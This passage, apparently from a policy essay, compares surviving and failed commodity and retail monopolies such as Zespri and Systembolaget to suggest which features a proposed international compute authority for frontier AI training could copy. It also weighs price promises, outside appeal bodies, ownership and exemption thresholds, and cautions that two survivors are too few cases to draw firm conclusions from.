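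Most of the bodies that lost their monopolies were also backed by law, so legal backing alone doesn't explain which monopolies survived. Governments can repeal such laws, as Canada's did. Every body in the table faced some outside supply, so its presence doesn't explain the difference either.

Zespri and Systembolaget have three other things in common. Neither promises to hold a price against the market. Zespri pays growers largely from what it earns, and Systembolaget adds a fixed markup to what suppliers charge. The Tin Council, De Beers, Caistab and Cocobod all made such promises and used up money keeping them when conditions changed. Zespri and Systembolaget also answer to someone outside the company who can hear complaints about unfair treatment. And people who dislike them can lawfully trade elsewhere, even if it is inconvenient.

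Two clear survivors are very few to learn from. Suppose that each of ten features has an even chance of appearing in any body and has no effect on survival. The chance that a particular feature appears in both survivors and in none of three failures is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance that at least one of the ten separates the two groups this way is about 27%. Someone who knows which bodies survived can also adjust the description of a feature until it fits the outcomes.

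The choice of cases adds to this problem, because the table favors bodies that left good records and omits many dull boards that lasted or failed quietly. Survival is also an imperfect measure of success. India's opium agency has survived despite decades of diversion, while USEC's role ended because it had finished its job. Politicians who believed farmers should be free to sell as they chose ended the Canadian Wheat Board's monopoly while the board was reasonably solvent. The features above deserve attention mainly because there are good reasons, independent of the table, to expect them to help.

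### What a compute authority could copy

Avoiding price promises would be the easiest feature to copy. The authority could limit the number or size of training runs and let the price of compute change, or it could auction permits. It should also avoid borrowing against chips. If it had to own them, governments could pay for them in advance and state in the founding law who would cover any losses.

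An outside body could also hear complaints. The Franzén test would suit an authority with several member countries, because judges applying it examine how each rule works in practice. If Malaysia were a member, a rule that gave American companies easier access to compute than equally secure Malaysian ones would fail. The appeal body would need its own engineers, because judges would find the safety evidence behind a refusal harder to review than how a retail monopoly selects its wines.

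Grower ownership, as at Zespri, would be a poor choice for a compute authority. Kiwifruit growers want their exporter to earn them money, which is its purpose. Developers who owned a compute authority would want more compute for themselves and less for their competitors, and neither wish has much to do with safety. Systembolaget, which is publicly owned and makes no private profit, is the better model. However, it sells a familiar product to a public that has lived with its rules for generations, whereas a compute authority would ask people to accept restrictions because of harms that mostly haven't happened yet.

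A compute authority would find the survivors' tolerance of outside supply hardest to copy. Each bottle that Swedes buy abroad does limited harm, whereas one unlicensed cluster could be enough for the training run that the authority was set up to prevent. The authority can't offer its critics a lawful way around the rules for frontier runs, but it can exempt everyone below the threshold. A high threshold would let most universities and companies use compute without a permit, much as New Zealand's kiwifruit growers can sell in Australia without Zespri. Fewer people would then have a reason to fight the authority, but increasingly capable models would fall outside its control as training became more efficient.
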